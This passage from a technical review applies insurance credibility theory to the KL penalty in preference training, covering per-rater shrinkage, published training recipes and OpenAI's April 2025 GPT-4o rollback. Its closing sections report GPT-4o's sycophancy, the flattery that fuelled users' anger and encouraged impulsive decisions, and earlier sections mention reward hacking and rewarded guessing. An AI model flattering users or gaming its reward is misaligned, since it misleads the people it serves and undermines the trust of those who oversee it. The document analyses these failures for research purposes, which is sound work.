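The benefit disappears by 32 attempts, as the formula predicts. It is larger at eight attempts than at four only because GRPO did worse with more attempts, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. With four attempts, two other models gained only 1.0 and 1.5 points. In all these runs, the training data were sorted by topic, so the running success rate could adapt to each topic and serve as a closer complement.

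This shrinkage applies only to the training baseline. The KL penalty stays at 0.001 for every prompt, regardless of the number of attempts, so EBPO doesn't test whether credibility weights should determine how far a policy moves from its reference model.

### Moving toward a verified answer

*VERPO* (2026) uses the word evidence in another sense. While the model trains on questions with known answers, a slowly updated copy of it, the teacher, rereads each response twice, once with the correct answer in view and once without extra information or with a wrong answer. At every token, the two readings give two probability distributions for what should come next. In the method's basic form, the training target moves from the uninformed distribution q₀ toward the informed one q₁:

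target = (1 − w) · q₀ + w · q₁

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and VERPO calculates it separately for each token as

w = h / (h + a · c + e)

The quantity h measures how well the correction agrees with the direction the reward would push the policy, and is zero if they conflict. The quantity c measures how far the correction would move the policy's distribution, and a and e are constants. The formula has the same form as n/(n + k), but h doesn't count observations. When half the attempts succeed, a correct response has an advantage of 0.5 whether the model made four attempts or a hundred, so h is the same either way.

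VERPO's target is an arithmetic mixture, whereas the credibility-weighted policy is a geometric one. If there are two possible next tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.001 without seeing the answer and 0.9 after seeing it, then at w = 0.5 the arithmetic mixture gives that token 0.45 and the geometric mixture gives it 0.09. At w = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.006. One very low probability can dominate the geometric mixture, as it can with several reference models. An arithmetic mixture is like following the informed distribution with probability w, which suits a hint that is either right or wrong. The geometric mixture is what the KL-penalized objective gives when the developer shrinks a noisy reward.

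On Llama-3.2-1B, the arithmetic version scored 60.2 on biology questions and 66.6 on chemistry. The geometric version collapsed on both after peaking at 20.9 and 31.1. However, the geometric runs also reversed the direction of the KL divergence in the training loss, so the mixture may not have caused the collapse.

Averaged over five benchmarks, VERPO beat the best stable competitor by 9.1 points on Llama-3.2-1B, 0.3 on Qwen3-4B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B. All the methods' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best checkpoint on the test questions. They also replaced the calculated weights with constant ones on the chemistry questions. A constant weight of 0.25 scored 73.3 on Qwen3-8B, well below VERPO's 80.3, but it beat VERPO on Qwen3-4B, 72.0 to 69.2. Constant weights failed altogether on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model.

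Like EBPO, VERPO uses a fixed-strength pull toward the reference, which it applies whether it accepts or rejects a correction. The reference is also the slowly updated teacher, without being given the answer, so it follows the policy instead of staying frozen.

### Reward gaps

*β-DPO* (2024) sets β anew for each batch of comparisons in DPO training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), β increases with the batch's average reward gap, which is the difference inside σ in the DPO loss, calculated with a fixed base value of β. This is meant to adapt β to the quality of the pairs, but the gap is a poor measure of the amount of evidence. As shown earlier, DPO fits the same gap to a small sample and a large one if the share of wins is the same, so a rule based on gaps would treat the two alike.

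Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, subtract a learned anchor û(x) from the reward and interpret it as a penalty for uncertainty. Since û depends only on the prompt, it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It can still help training, because comparing each response with the anchor separately lets the method learn from good and bad responses that don't come in pairs.

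### Current accuracy

Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, loosen the penalty when the model is failing. If p is the share of correct answers in the current batch, the penalty is

β · (tanh(p) + 1)/2

The multiplier is 0.50 when every answer is wrong, 0.73 when half are right and 0.88 when all are right. Lin and colleagues reason that a reference model is a weak prior for problems the policy can't solve and a more useful one for problems it can. In credibility terms, they are judging the quality of the complement, and a poor complement does deserve less weight. But p measures the current policy, which may have become much better than the reference. Each batch has 2,048 attempts, so p is also precise, even though each prompt has only eight attempts.

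On Qwen3-8B-Base, this rule alone raised the average chance of solving a problem within 32 attempts from 74.0% to 75.2% over six benchmarks. The whole gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved 22 of 30 problems instead of 19. Scores fell on three benchmarks and stayed the same on two. The baseline used a constant β = 0.02, while the adjusted penalty stayed between 0.010 and 0.018. Lin and colleagues didn't test a lower constant such as 0.015, so the improvement may have come from the penalty being weaker on average rather than from its timing.

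### Distance from the reference model

Under the earlier normal model, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to reach a chosen divergence responds to the amount of evidence only indirectly. Without credibility weighting, the divergence is (τ² + s²/n)/(2β²), which equals τ²/(2Zβ²). Holding this constant makes β proportional to 1/√Z, whereas the credibility formula makes it proportional to 1/Z. With k = 20, reducing the judgments per response from 80 to 5 lowers Z from 0.8 to 0.2, so the controller doubles β, while the credibility formula quadruples it. The controller thus adjusts β in the right direction but by too little, and it applies a single β to every prompt.

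In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a different controller. They train a small model by reinforcement learning, then reward a larger model for choosing tokens that this training made more likely in the small one. By the formula behind DPO, this reward equals the original reward divided by the small model's penalty coefficient β, plus a constant for each prompt. β can't be recovered by comparing the small model before and after training, so the scale of the reward is unknown. After each step, the controller raises the larger model's penalty by 1% if the average reward is positive and lowers it by 1% if the average is negative, keeping the penalty between 0.5 and 2.5.

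Feng and colleagues also tested a range of constant penalties and found that the best value differed between pairs of models. They warn that a high reward can mean the larger model has drifted into text where the comparison between the two small models is unreliable. This supports adapting the penalty to the scale of the reward. They present their controller as a way to avoid tuning the penalty for each pair, but do not claim that it beats the best constant for that pair.

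### Evidence against a tuned constant

No experiment appears to have compared a penalty that varies with the amount of evidence against a well-tuned constant β. Ono and colleagues come closest by comparing a fixed β with an ensemble and with AdvPO, since the ensemble's disagreement and AdvPO's data matrix both reflect the amount of evidence to some degree. They tuned β only for the two smaller models, so only three of their settings are relevant here. The ensemble did worse than the fixed β in both summarization settings and better in the instruction setting. AdvPO did better than the fixed β in two settings and worse on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B.

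Even in these settings, the constant penalty β was not tuned well. Ono and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. On instructions, the best of them left Qwen2.5 1.5B at 26.9%, below its starting score of 37.8%. A larger β should have done better, because a large enough one would have kept the policy close to its starting point. For Pythia 1B, the best value was 0.01 and the next one tried was 0.1, so a better constant may lie between them.

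The sweep shows that SignCert-PO can't replace the penalty. With β = 0.001, true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the fixed penalty alone.

A fair test would try more closely spaced constant penalties, allow every method the same early stopping, and use preference data in which some cases have far more comparisons than others. If every case had the same number of comparisons, the credibility-weighted penalty would be constant too.

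## Ratings from individual people and small groups

Ratings from individual people provide the uneven amounts of evidence that such a test needs, since some people rate more than a hundred responses and others only a few. People also disagree partly because their tastes differ. A person with few ratings is like a small employer with a short claims record, and all the raters together are like the insurer's portfolio.

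However, an estimate for one person usually shrinks toward the average of all raters, whereas the credibility-weighted policy shrinks toward the reference model. The difference is largest for a new user. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) points out that, before a person has made any choices, a model's estimate of their preferences comes entirely from the prior. A new user gets the policy trained for everybody if the prior is the population's reward, or the reference model if the prior is a reward of zero.

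### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the credibility formula to PRISM, a public data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored language models' responses from 0 to 100. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It takes one reward model trained on everybody's comparisons and assumes that each person converts its reward into a score along a straight line:

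score = slope · reward + offset + noise

A generous rater has a high offset, and a person who spreads scores widely between good and bad responses has a steep slope. PEBS fits a line to each person's ratings, then mixes the person's slope with the population's slope, and does the same for the offset. The weight on the person's own value is

Z = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true slopes (or offsets) between people, and V is the sampling variance of the person's fitted value. V is proportional to 1/n, so the formula again reduces to n/(n + k). Raj estimates τ² as Bühlmann and Straub did and replaces a negative estimate with zero.

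In his estimates, the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 23.5 points and the offsets have a variance of 115.7, so k for the offset is 23.5²/115.7, or about 4.8 ratings. The slopes have a variance of 26.2, so k for the slope is about 21 if the rewards of the responses a person rated have a variance of 1. A person with six ratings, the fewest in the study, gets a weight of 0.56 on their own offset and 0.22 on their own slope. For a person with 144 ratings, the most in the study, the weights are 0.97 and 0.87.

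Raj tested four ways of predicting held-out scores for 1,394 people. The errors are root mean squared errors, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 |
| One line for the whole population | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the single population line. Most of that gain came from fitting a separate line to each person, which reduced the error by 7.02% without shrinkage. The gain was smaller in stricter tests: 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones, and 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. P-GenRM, which sorts people into learned types, did better in the held-out conversation test, with a reduction of 8.13%. Raj also applied PEBS to 15,000 harmfulness ratings by 100 people, and the error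 fell by 9.66%.

### How many ratings a person needs

The case for shrinkage is stronger when each person has few ratings. Raj repeated the test with limited numbers of ratings per person. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the population line, while shrunken lines beat it from five ratings onward. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the population line, so Raj's rule is to use the population line until a person has given five ratings.

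Under Bühlmann's assumptions, no such minimum should exist, because the best mixture beats the collective mean even after one observation. With the variances above, three ratings should give the offset a weight of 0.39. The harm near three ratings therefore suggests that the estimated weights were wrong. One likely cause is that a line through three ratings can have almost any slope if the three rewards are similar. A few extreme slopes could inflate the estimate of τ², which would raise everyone's Z.

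### Why pair accuracy cannot change

PEBS cannot improve a reward model's ability to pick the better of two responses. If response A has a higher reward than response B, then multiplying both rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset leaves A ahead. Pair accuracy was 68.34% with both the population line and the shrunken lines. Best-of-N sampling would also select the same response. A negative slope would reverse the order, but only one of the 1,394 people had one after shrinkage, and this did not change the measured accuracy.

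Most of the improvement in predicted scores came from shrinking the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. Some of the gain from offsets appears even if the rewards are shuffled, because knowing that a person rates generously helps predict their scores whatever they are rating, but not which response they prefer.

The policy formula shows what a developer could use. If a person's calibrated score replaces the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to

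π_ref(y) · exp((slope · r(y) + offset)/β)

The offset cancels, like any constant added to every reward. The slope has the same effect as changing the penalty from β to β/slope. In the running example, where B has a reward advantage of 2 and β is 1, a slope of 1.5 raises B's probability from 0.65 to 0.83, and a slope of 0.5 lowers it to 0.40. PEBS thus gives each person a separate penalty and pulls it toward the population's penalty when that person has few ratings, whereas the credibility-weighted policy would raise the penalty. A steep slope doesn't necessarily justify a weaker penalty, since a person may use the whole scale without having stronger preferences than anyone else.

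Raj reports one reinforcement learning test, of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on PRISM prompts. With the uncorrected reward, quality collapsed once the KL divergence reached 1.0. Quality held up with the PEBS correction, and the final score from a judge was 2.16 points higher. Changing the slope is equivalent to changing β, so the uncorrected reward might have done as well with a larger β. Raj does not discuss this comparison.

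He also used corrected rewards to relabel the comparisons, then trained new policies with DPO. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points in a single run with one model and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with another. Relabeling changes the training data, so the argument about positive slopes does not apply to these gains.

### A forecast that failed on ordinal data

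By Bühlmann's error formula, using the shrunken offset instead of the population's lowers the expected squared error by Zτ². The slope contributes a similar term. Raj averages these gains over people to forecast from a small pilot whether PEBS is worth using on a new data set. On four data sets with continuous ratings, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain, although in one of them the groups were so large that shrinkage hardly mattered.

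On MultiPref, where people state preferences between responses on a five-point scale, the formula forecast a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj attributes the failure to the assumption that ratings are normally distributed around each person's line, which does not hold for five ordered categories. He suggests a Beta-binomial model or one with heavier tails, but tested neither. The failure matters because preference training mostly uses choices between two responses, which are even coarser than five-point ratings. The Beta prior derived earlier for IPO suits these choices better than a straight line does.

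### Learning what a person prefers

To change which response a model gives, a method has to learn how people's preferences differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed PReF, which writes a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards:

r(x, y) = λ₁ · φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ · φ₂(x, y) + …

PReF learns base rewards from many people's comparisons, so a new user's answers only have to determine a handful of weights λ. One base reward might measure formality and another conciseness.

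With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted preferences 10% to 15% better than a single reward model for all users, measured by the area under the ROC curve. A separate reward model for each person did poorly with so little data and needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) also found that separate reward models did worse than a shared one at choosing personalized product reviews.

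Most of the people in the PReF experiments were simulated. One data set had 84 artificial users with two traits each, and the other used GPT-4o to simulate PRISM participants. In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF's answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%) after 15 comparisons. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT. They may have had similar tastes, so a single profile fitted to all of them might have done as well.

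The base rewards have to capture what people disagree about. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) developed a nearly identical method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* and tested it on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text. After ten comparisons, it correctly predicted about 70% of a new person's choices. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unadapted, because that model had learned its features without distinguishing between raters. If half the raters like humor and half dislike it, a model fitted to their average preference is unlikely to learn a feature for humor, and refitting the last layer to one person's answers cannot add a missing feature.

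*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of uncertainty about each person, which shrinks as the person gives more answers. The training loss also gives a comparison less weight when the styles a person likes favor different responses. That weight can stay low no matter how many answers the person gives, so it partly measures breadth of taste rather than lack of evidence.

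### The choice of target

PReF fits the weights λ with a penalty that pulls them toward zero, so if a person has given no answers, all their weights are zero and the optimal policy is the reference model. In this respect, PReF is closer than PEBS to the credibility-weighted policy.

Whether it is better to shrink toward the population or toward zero depends on how typical the person is. Suppose the reference model gives B with probability 0.20, the population favors B by 2, a new user's five comparisons favor A by 1, and k is 5, so Z is 0.5. Shrinking toward the population gives B an advantage of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and raises its probability to 0.29, which is further from what this person seems to want. Shrinking toward zero gives B an advantage of −0.5 and lowers its probability to 0.13. If the five comparisons instead favored B by 2, as the population does, the probability of B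 would be 0.65 with the population target and only 0.40 with the zero target.

As with topics and prompts, a developer can use both targets in sequence, shrinking the population's reward toward zero and then each person's reward toward the shrunken population reward. The number of raters determines how far the shared policy moves from the reference model, and the number of answers from one person determines how far that person's policy moves from the shared one.

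*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different target, an equal mixture of models. Its method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts from a library of models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, and averages their parameters with weights inferred from a person's choices. The weights are equal before the person makes any choices. The method then computes a posterior distribution over the weights and uses its mean, so the merged model moves away from the equal mixture as the person makes more choices.

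The posterior also gives an interval for each weight. In simulations, 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is weak evidence that the method learned from the comparisons, because Shen and colleagues drew the true values from the method's own prior. Intervals based on the prior alone contained the true values 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower. When Shen and colleagues fitted a prior twice as concentrated as the true one, coverage fell to between 70.6% and 77.1%. With so few comparisons, the intervals are reliable only to the extent that the prior is. An insurer would estimate the prior from its portfolio, but Shen and colleagues do not use other people's data to set theirs.

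With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the merged model beat the equal mixture in 64% to 92% of decided judgments, depending on the task. Against a model merged using maximum likelihood weights, which were fitted without a prior, it won only 28% of judgments on radiology summaries, 45% on image captions and 43% on stories. Shrinkage made the weights vary much less from one sample of comparisons to another, but it did not improve the answers. One reason may be that, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, accurate preference weights are not necessarily the best weights for merging models.

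### The cost to unusual raters

Shrinkage pulls hardest on the estimates for people with few ratings. If these people come disproportionately from groups with unusual preferences, a method that lowers the average error may still serve them badly. Raj raises this concern himself, noting that PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 people (28.1%).

That figure compares PEBS with the population line, so for these 392 people, shrinking completely to that line would have worked better than shrinking partway. Some of them probably fall in this group only because of which ratings Raj happened to hold out. A better measure of the harm from shrinkage is the share of people who had lower errors with a separate line, which was at most 22.7%.

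The formula also implies that, for a person with six ratings, shrinkage gives a larger expected squared error than a separate estimate only if the person's true offset is more than 18 points from the average. If offsets follow a normal distribution, this is true of about 9% of people. Shrinkage reduces the expected error for everyone else with six ratings, including many whose offsets are somewhat unusual. However, a developer cannot tell from six ratings who belongs to the 9%.

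Unlike a wrong offset, a wrong preference changes the policy. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately reward models predict the choices of people with rare preferences, using two data sets where this minority made up about 15% of users. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
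|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalized reward model (P-RLHF) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| P-RLHF trained further on minority data | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On DSP, the shared model's accuracy for the minority was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so shrinking estimates of these people's preferences toward the majority's moves them toward the opposite of what these people want. Personalization helped a great deal but left a gap. On Personal-LLM, two other personalized methods did no better for the minority than the shared model. The experiment does not isolate the effect of shrinkage, because the gap also reflects how little minority data the models had.

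### Subgroup averages as targets

Shrinking each person's estimate toward the average of similar people, as insurers do when they sort employers into classes, works only if the classes explain a good part of the differences between people. Raj tested six traits in PRISM: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

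If a developer used the average offset for each gender as the target, τ² would fall by about 1.8%, and the weight on the offset of a person with six ratings would fall from 0.557 to 0.552. Such a small change rules out demographic targets for how people use a rating scale, but not for what they prefer, which traits such as political orientation could influence more.

Attitudes may be a better basis for subgroups. *Who and What?* (2026) fitted the same model of how people label harmful language to two samples of annotators. The only annotator characteristic with an effect of its own in both samples was how much importance annotators placed on care, as measured by a questionnaire about moral intuitions. Around 40% of the effects that replicated were interactions between a person's characteristics and features of the text, so even a well-chosen subgroup may need a different target for each kind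 of prompt.

Zhao and colleagues define subgroups by preference instead. Their method, PAFO, trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' reward differences. The final model therefore needs group labels only during training. PAFO raised minority accuracy by almost 5 points over P-RLHF on both data sets without lowering majority accuracy. This result is the best evidence for subgroup targets, but the researchers knew which group each user belonged to. With real users, a developer would have to infer the groups from the same sparse answers.

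### Audits

Raj recommends auditing the results for minority raters whenever decisions depend on unusual people. With little data, auditing individuals is too imprecise to be useful. If a reward model is right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate based on six comparisons from one person has a standard error of 19 percentage points. For a group of 70 people with six comparisons each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, or somewhat more if each person's answers are correlated.

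A group audit can therefore detect large gaps like those in the table if the auditor looks at the right groups. A demographic audit could miss a minority whose members have similar preferences but differ in age and region. Zhao and colleagues use a better measure, the slope of accuracy against how common a person's preferences are. On Personal-LLM, the slope was 0.77 for the shared model, 0.52 for P-RLHF and 0.42 for PAFO. An audit of PEBS would also need to check predicted scores, because shrinkage would not change pair accuracy.

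*One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses gaps in prediction accuracy between people by automatically giving more weight in training to those whose choices the model predicts worst. They include some people with distinctive preferences and some whose answers are inconsistent. Credibility theory would give the inconsistent people less weight, since their answers are noisier.

### Collecting more ratings

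More ratings from the same person reduce the pull toward the majority without requiring defined groups. With Raj's variances, going from 6 ratings to 20 raises a person's weight from 0.56 to 0.81 for the offset and from 0.22 to 0.49 for the slope. Choosing questions well reduces the number needed. In PReF, 15 questions about the pairs of responses with the most uncertainty were as informative as more than 40 random ones. But many people will not answer even 15. Even PRISM's participants, who were taking part in a study, held only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to Lee and colleagues.

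A limited budget also forces a choice between more people and more ratings from each. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a reward model's average error on its training data and its error on the whole population. For a given model and many raters, the bound is roughly

√( 2 · log(2/δ) · (W/n + B)/m )

Here m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons from each, W is the average variance of the error within a rater, and B is the variance between raters. W and B are the two variances of credibility theory. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. More comparisons per rater reduce only W/n, while more raters reduce the whole expression, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person.

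For a fixed number of ratings, collecting one per person gives the most precise estimate of the population's average offset but poor estimates for individuals. With PRISM's variances, one rating from each of 10,000 people gives the average a standard error of 0.26 points, but each person's own offset gets a weight of only 0.17. Fifty ratings from each of 200 people raise that weight to 0.91 but also raise the standard error to 0.80. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have only about ten members in a sample of 200, too few to learn much about what people in that group have in common. A developer could collect a few ratings from many people to learn the shared features, then ask more questions of those whose first answers the shared model predicts badly.

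## Published training recipes and a feedback failure in a deployed model

Laboratories that train widely used models have more preference data than most researchers, and some publish their settings. No published recipe appears to set β based on the amount of evidence. Developers copy a value from earlier work, or try several and keep the one that scores best.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, releases its models with their training details. *OLMo* (2024) used β = 0.1 for DPO, following an earlier recipe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the next generation, which Ai2 also trained on problems whose answers a program can check. For this training, Ai2 tried four values of β from 0.03 to 0.1. It chose 0.1 for the 13-billion-parameter model and a lower value for the 7-billion-parameter one, although both trained on the same problems. For DPO in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 varied the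 learning rate and the size of the data set but kept β at 5, whereas the credibility formula would have called for a smaller penalty as the evidence grew.

DeepSeek comes closer to adjusting the penalty for the quality of the evidence. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work best. DeepSeek based this on results in each domain rather than on a measure of noise. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) adjusted the reward model instead. According to Lambert, its training loss required a larger reward gap when raters strongly preferred one response. The size of the gap depended on the strength of the preference, not on how many people shared it.

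The table also includes InstructGPT, Ai2's Tülu 3 (2024) and two models that learned mainly from checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large reasoning model, and *Euston* (2026) describes a small one trained to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims.

| Model | Source of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Reward model | 0.01 |
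| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | Reward model | 0.005 |
| OLMo | Comparisons (DPO) | 0.1 |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Comparisons (length-normalized DPO) | 5 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Checkable answers | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Checkable answers, later also reward models | 0.001 |
| Euston | Checkable answers | 0.001 |
| Olmo 3 | Checkable answers | No penalty |

### Different reward scales

The values of β span a factor of 5,000, but we can infer little from this about how cautious the developers were, because the optimal policy depends on r/β. A developer who multiplies every reward by 10 must also multiply β by 10 to get the same policy.

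Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log ratio by the number of tokens in that response. If both responses have 500 tokens, β = 5 works like β = 5/500 = 0.01 in ordinary DPO. For responses of this length, Olmo 3's penalty is therefore a tenth as strong as OLMo's, even though its β is 50 times as large. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which also rescales DPO's rewards, searched β values from 0.3 to 3 for its own method and from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO.

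DeepSeek-R1 and Euston used GRPO, which subtracts a group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Lambert notes that GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the division doesn't rescale the penalty. On the original reward scale, the penalty's strength is therefore β times the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 attempts at a question are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a β of 0.001 works like 0.0005. If only one is correct, it works like 0.00024. With a fixed β, the penalty's effective strength therefore varies between prompts with the spread of the scores, not with the number of attempts.

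With a penalty this small, the closed-form solution has little practical use. It would multiply the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by at least e^2000, so the length of training does more than β to limit how far the policy moves.

In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek used rewards from preference models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Credibility theory would also give a less reliable reward less influence. But DeepSeek limited these rewards because of the hacking, not a shortage of data, since it had 66,000 comparisons for helpfulness alone.

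It also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, because a policy may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. R1-Zero, an earlier version, trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replacing the reference worked better than lowering β. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises keeping the original reference if it is meant to preserve the model's abilities, because each replacement weakens that protection.

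Published values of β are weak evidence about the best penalty. Developers choose the best of a few values on their own benchmarks and rarely report failed runs. They also change many settings from one model to the next, so comparing OLMo 2 with Olmo 3 can't isolate the effect of β.

### Dropping the penalty for checkable answers

Ai2 removed the penalty from Olmo 3's training on checkable answers to let the policy change more freely, and found that training remained stable. Lambert's other recent examples include GLM-5, whose developers dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models, which Moonshot AI trains without any reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose to use none (β = 0).

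Credibility theory explains part of this trend. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one makes few mistakes, so the noise variance and k are close to zero, and Z is close to 1 after a single check. But the credibility-weighted penalty then falls to β, not to zero, and so still protects skills that the program never tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective does not refer to the original model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

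The high credibility also applies only to what the program checks. Euston received a reward of 1 for a correct "true" or "false" regardless of its reasoning. If half of the attempts reason correctly and half guess, a third of the rewarded attempts are guesses. *Euston* acknowledges that its low penalty leaves the policy very free to change, which makes a separate test of general ability essential.

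Developers have other reasons to drop the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that subtracting the penalty from the reward at every token penalizes long responses more, which can discourage the lengthy reasoning that hard problems need. DeepSeek avoided this by putting the penalty in the loss. The penalty also takes memory and computing time, because the training system has to run the reference model on every response. The developers of Olmo 3, GLM-5 and TMax justified dropping the penalty by citing faster learning or higher reward, but the lower memory and computing needs may have made the decision easier.

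Training without a penalty has had mixed results. Lambert shows a run in which the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, and calls this a healthy pattern. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the reward kept rising while results on held-out tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300, and recommends a β of at least 0.001. Lambert adds that in long tasks with many tool calls, divergence from the copy of the policy that generated the responses is the more pressing problem, and that newer recipes limit that divergence instead.

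DeepSeek has since changed the role of the KL divergence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and programming, then training a single model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten of them. The weights typically reflect each expert's importance, not the amount of evidence behind it. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the policy, which grades attempts against written criteria. This requires few human annotations, but a model that grades its own work may repeat its mistakes, and more grading by the same model would not expose them.

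### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

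OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

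The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because its metrics also included thumbs ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, that bias affects both the training and the test.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the strength of any KL penalty, the number of ratings, or a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. Without these, readers can't tell how much the ratings contributed or whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the problem. The episode does illustrate a weakness of the credibility formula, which adds almost no restraint when there are many ratings, even if they all share a bias. With k = 20, a million ratings give a Z of 0.99998.

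### What correlated judgments are worth

Judgments that share an error are correlated, like injuries from a single explosion. If each has a noise variance of s² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(s²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The n judgments therefore carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 10,000 judgments are worth about 20. A hundred are already worth 17, and no number of them is worth more than 1/ρ = 20. If k is also 20, Z can't exceed 0.5.

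The cap on Z for biased claims records gives the same limit. If all judgments of a response share an error with variance b², Z can't exceed τ²/(τ² + b²). In the running example, s² is 4 and τ² is 0.2. A correlation of 0.05 implies b² = 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which limits Z to 0.5. With an estimated advantage of 2 and β = 1, B's probability is then at most 0.40, compared with 0.65 under full trust.

Actuaries' usual estimate of τ² makes the problem worse. Shared errors make average ratings vary between responses, just as real differences in quality do, so the estimate would include both and come out at τ² + b² = 0.4. With 80 judgments per response, this would give Z = 0.89, while the correct weight is 0.45.

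For DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness comparisons, DeepSeek had a language model judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the results. This reduces random variation and any preference for the first response, but not other biases that the judge shows every time.

### Measuring a shared bias

To estimate b², a developer needs a second measure of quality with errors unrelated to the users' bias, such as expert checks of accuracy or users' opinions several weeks later. Collecting more ratings of the same kind isn't enough. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could provide such a measure.

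The developer would put both measures on the same scale and compare them for many kinds of response. The variance of the differences, minus the noise variance of each measure, estimates b². If the differences have a variance of 0.35, and the noise variance is 0.01 for the ratings and 0.14 for the second measure, the estimate of b² is 0.20. The estimate will be too low if the second measure shares the bias, for example because experts enjoy flattery too.

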